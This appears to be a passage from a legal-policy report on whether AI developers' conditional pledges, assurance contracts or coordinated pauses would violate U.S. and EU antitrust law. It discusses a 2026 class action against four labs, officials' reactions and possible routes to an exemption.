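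A public conditional offer carries the least risk before rivals respond, although the Federal Trade Commission has occasionally acted against companies that invited rivals to collude, even when the rivals didn't accept. The risk grows once rivals respond. In a 1939 case, a cinema chain sent eight film distributors a letter that demanded new terms and named all eight as recipients. The distributors accepted the main demands, and the Supreme Court found an agreement among them without direct proof that they had discussed it.

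An offer that named three rivals, a starting date and a duration would be more believable than Anthropic's statement of June 2026, but a rival could turn it into an agreement with a one-word reply. Anthropic's statement was less specific, which made it weaker as a promise but legally safer.

Developers sign an assurance contract, so nobody has to infer an agreement. The activation threshold gives them little protection because Section 1 covers the agreement itself. Developers could in principle break the law by signing a contract that never took effect, although customers would have no losses to sue over. A high threshold also leaves customers with fewer alternatives if the contract takes effect. ICLE, a research centre for law and economics, wants the government to restore a safe harbour from 2000 for collaborations with no more than 20 percent of the market. If five developers had market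 shares of 35, 25, 20, 12 and 8 percent, only the two smallest could work together within that limit. The old safe harbour also did not cover agreements that were illegal per se.

A bond makes the antitrust problem worse because it penalizes a developer for supplying the market. Cartels have used the same device. Under the International Steel Cartel of 1926, steelmakers that exceeded their quotas paid $4 into a common fund for each extra ton. Illegality could also weaken the bond. Courts generally won't enforce a contract that illegally restrains trade, so a developer that released its model early might sue to recover its deposit. If it had a 40 percent chance of winning, a $20 billion bond would deter it no more than a $12 billion bond it had no chance of recovering.

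Felstead considers separate contracts with one auditor more defensible. Suppose each of five developers promises the auditor to stop work if its own model fails a test. Each promise could make sense even if nobody else signed, so the five contracts are weak evidence of an agreement among the developers. But in the coordinated pausing scheme described earlier, a developer also has to stop when a competitor's model fails. Few companies would accept that duty unless their competitors had accepted it too.

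American courts have dealt with conditional agreements of this kind before. In the 1990s, the retailer Toys "R" Us persuaded toy makers, one at a time, to restrict what they sold to discount warehouse clubs. Several agreed on condition that their competitors did the same. In 2000 an appeals court upheld the FTC's finding that the toy makers had in effect agreed with one another.

Developers could reduce the antitrust risk by removing the duty to stop when a competitor's model fails a test. They would then have ordinary if-then commitments with an independent judge, and a developer that tested its model honestly could again be the only one to stop.

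### The class action of September 2026

On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, four paying subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in the federal court for the Northern District of California. They want to represent paying subscribers nationwide, as Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*.

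Legal 500's *Demandados por querer ir más despacio* (2026) explains the plaintiffs' theory that Amodei's essay proposed an agreement and his rivals publicly accepted it the same day. According to The Intelligencer's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026), the plaintiffs trace the coordination to the July staff letter. They argue that slower progress makes their subscriptions less valuable.

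The plaintiffs also argue that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous", a line quoted in CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. This applies the principle of the engineers' case to AI. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google And SpaceXAI Sued Over Alleged Deal* (2026), the plaintiffs object to what they call a "shortcut", in which companies act together instead of each being accountable for its own models. They don't object if one company slows down for safety reasons, or if companies ask the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption.

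Press reports don't specify the relief the plaintiffs want. Antitrust law lets customers who win recover three times their losses and ask for a court order against the agreement. If 30 million subscribers each lost $1 of value a month for six months, their losses would be $180 million and the award $540 million. The plaintiffs could collect the whole award from any one defendant. The award would be much smaller than the bonds considered earlier, but business customers could also sue.

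The four companies did not immediately comment on the suit. As of 19 November, the court had not decided whether they broke the law.

The plaintiffs have a difficult case. They must allege facts that make an agreement plausible, and "Dario is right" doesn't commit SpaceXAI to anything. The one specific promise that OpenAI matched concerned outside evaluators, who don't limit output. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google also kept releasing new models that autumn. The July letter is weak evidence too, because its signers asked for government action, and the Supreme Court generally protects competitors who jointly lobby for laws, even ones that would reduce competition.

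The plaintiffs' best evidence is that rival executives publicly endorsed slower progress within hours of one another, in response to an essay that proposed common limits. Altman also wrote that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an antitrust exemption, though he was referring to giving the public confidence in safety.

The companies' most obvious defence is that they never promised one another anything definite. They would lose that defence if they signed a pledge specific enough for a rival to rely on. Even a weak suit can discourage them from signing, because the plaintiffs may get access to internal messages if the case goes forward. Felstead expects a company's chief lawyer to worry about years of litigation, further class actions and state attorneys general, who can sue regardless of what federal officials think.

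### What officials have said

In his essay, Amodei asked the government to mediate between the developers, or at least to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies have since approached Congress and federal regulators about a much broader exemption that would let them pursue a coordinated slowdown.

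The response was mostly cool. An analysis published by Mondaq collects the main statements from September:

- Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, said that "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that the leading companies would be protecting themselves from competitors.
- Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, suggested that existing law could accommodate safety work. He promised a meeting to any frontier developer with a concern.
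- Lina Khan, a former FTC chair, said that existing laws already cover dangerous and defective products and contain no exemption for AI.
- Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the antitrust division, said that AI companies don't need to coordinate to deliver safe products, and that legitimate work on safety and security needs no exemption.

In the Senate, the Republican Josh Hawley said "there is no world" in which he would agree to an exemption.

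Woodward and Kanter were mainly discussing cooperation on safety, which is an easier question than whether rivals may slow down together. Woodward pointed to a 2014 policy statement in which the two agencies reassured companies that share information about cyberattacks. That statement covers technical details such as an attack's signature. According to the Mondaq analysis, it doesn't necessarily settle anything about the pace of development or the timing of releases. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Miller also sees more room for joint safety work than the argument over a waiver suggests. But according to Legal 500, his law firm, Vinson & Elkins, considers the rule of reason a fragile defence for an agreement to slow innovation.

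Developers can therefore probably warn one another about incidents, share defensive techniques and run some joint tests without an exemption, but that does not make it safe for them to agree on a pause. Kanter has said that companies can make safe products without coordinating. His remark leaves out the problem conditional pledges are meant to address, that a careful company may lose ground to competitors while it waits.

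### Ways to make a pledge lawful

Developers could seek legal protection in several ways, and the strongest forms require Congress to act.

| Route | What developers would get | Protection from private suits |
|---|---|---|
| Business review letter | The Justice Department's current view of one specific plan | None directly |
| New guidelines on collaboration | General rules and perhaps safe harbours | None directly, but courts may find them persuasive |
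| Changes to the law on joint research | The rule of reason and a limit on damages | Partial |
| Exemption | Immunity for the conduct it covers | Full, if Congress writes it that way |
| Legal duty to stop | A rule that replaces the agreement | Nearly full, for conduct the law requires |

Developers could seek a business review letter without any new law. They would describe their plan, and the Justice Department would state whether it intended to challenge the plan. *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a U.S. Chamber of Commerce survey of antitrust experts, found that most respondents opposed a formal exemption but saw value in such letters or other guidance. One respondent doubted that the current agencies would handle the task well.

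The FTC and the Justice Department are revising their guidelines on collaboration between competitors, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). In December 2024 they withdrew the previous version, issued in 2000, over the dissent of Andrew Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner. Felstead wants the new version to explain when courts should judge a pause under the rule of reason.

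Antitrust guidance depends on the administration in power. In 2019 the Justice Department investigated four carmakers that had agreed with California to meet stricter emissions limits than the federal government wanted. It closed the case a few months later without charges, but other companies could see that similar agreements might get them investigated. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* quotes President Trump calling fears of an AI takeover a "HOAX", so his administration might not be sympathetic to developers who agree to slow down.

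The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to judge joint research under the rule of reason and can limit plaintiffs to actual rather than triple damages. It does not cover agreements that restrict output. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, proposes that Congress permit such restrictions when they demonstrably reduce risk, under a transparent process with a time limit and a right of review. The change could apply only when a specific trigger occurs, such as the discovery of a new dangerous capability. Coordinated pausing would fit those terms much better than a general promise to slow down.

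Congress could instead pass an exemption modelled on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies that exchange information about cyber threats. Such an exemption would cover the conversations Amodei wanted to have. To protect an assurance contract or a bond, it would also have to cover agreements on output, which is much more to ask of Congress.

Felstead argues that the cleanest solution would be a law requiring every developer to stop at a stated capability threshold, because a company that obeys the law isn't conspiring with its competitors. The bill Amodei outlined in November would work this way. Developers may campaign together for such a law.

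The White House accord of 29 September shows that official encouragement provides little protection. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) reports that the signatories agreed to meet regularly and set safety standards. Legal 500 points out that the government brought together companies whose customers were suing them over alleged voluntary coordination, but gave them no immunity. In 1940, the Supreme Court rejected oil companies' defence that federal officials had known of and approved their scheme to prop up petrol prices.

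### The case against an exemption

Opponents fear that an antitrust exemption would mainly help the companies that already lead. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for one "a ruse". Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, believes many AI companies hold their safety views sincerely. But he told Tom's Hardware that they "don't have huge moats" and are vulnerable to cheaper models (*AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*). Companies in that position have a commercial reason to want common limits.

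In the two-firm game described earlier, a cartel and a sincere safety pact can have the same payoffs, which makes the firms' motives hard to separate. Each firm's score rises from 2 to 3 when both hold back. The extra point could come from a lower risk of disaster, which benefits the public, or from spending less on training and selling old models for longer, at customers' expense.

Companies have abused joint control of technology before. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the largest American carmakers of agreeing for years to delay pollution-reducing equipment. The carmakers settled without admitting guilt. One of the Chamber's experts warned of a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety.

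Some of the devices described in earlier sections would add to antitrust suspicion. For example, reserving computing capacity for smaller developers that join a pause looks like paying a competitor to stay out of the market. The Supreme Court ruled in 2013 that such payments between drug companies can violate antitrust law.

These are strong arguments against a broad exemption but weaker against a narrow one. Congress could protect only pauses that an independent adjudicator starts after a failed test, require a fixed expiry date and published reasons, and keep the ban on discussing prices or customers. A sincere developer would give up little by accepting those terms, while a cartel would lose control over when the pause began. But the leading companies would still get a temporary break from competition, and several of the Chamber's experts don't trust Congress to write the rules well. One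 prefers direct regulation because it wouldn't depend on the developers' incentives.

### European Union law

An American exemption wouldn't protect developers in Europe. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans agreements and "concerted practices" that restrict competition, and specifically mentions limits on technical development. The European Commission can fine a company up to 10 percent of its worldwide annual revenue.

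A concerted practice is looser than an agreement. Competitors can engage in one by knowingly replacing competition with cooperation, even if they never agree on any terms. Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026) reports that a senior Commission official made this point in March about pricing software. The same rule would make it riskier to answer a rival's public offer with a public promise.

Europe also has rules that favour joint research, but the reasoning behind them doesn't suit a pause. The relevant regulation, as quoted in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, lists "a quicker launch" of new products among the benefits for consumers.

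Two earlier cases suggest which agreements the Commission might allow. In 2021 it fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required. Daimler escaped a fine by reporting the cartel. The Commission treated the agreement as illegal even though the companies hadn't fixed prices. But in 1999 it allowed makers of nearly all the washing machines sold in Europe to stop producing their least efficient models, partly because lower pollution would benefit society as a whole.

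The European Commission allowed the washing machine agreement under an exception, now in Article 101(3), for agreements that bring improvements and give consumers a fair share of the benefit. The agreement must also restrict competition no more than necessary and leave some competition in place. A pause limited to models that failed a danger test would resemble the washing machine agreement more than a general slowdown would, and customers would be among the people it protected. Since 2004, however, companies have had to judge for themselves whether they qualify, so developers might learn only after pausing that they did not.
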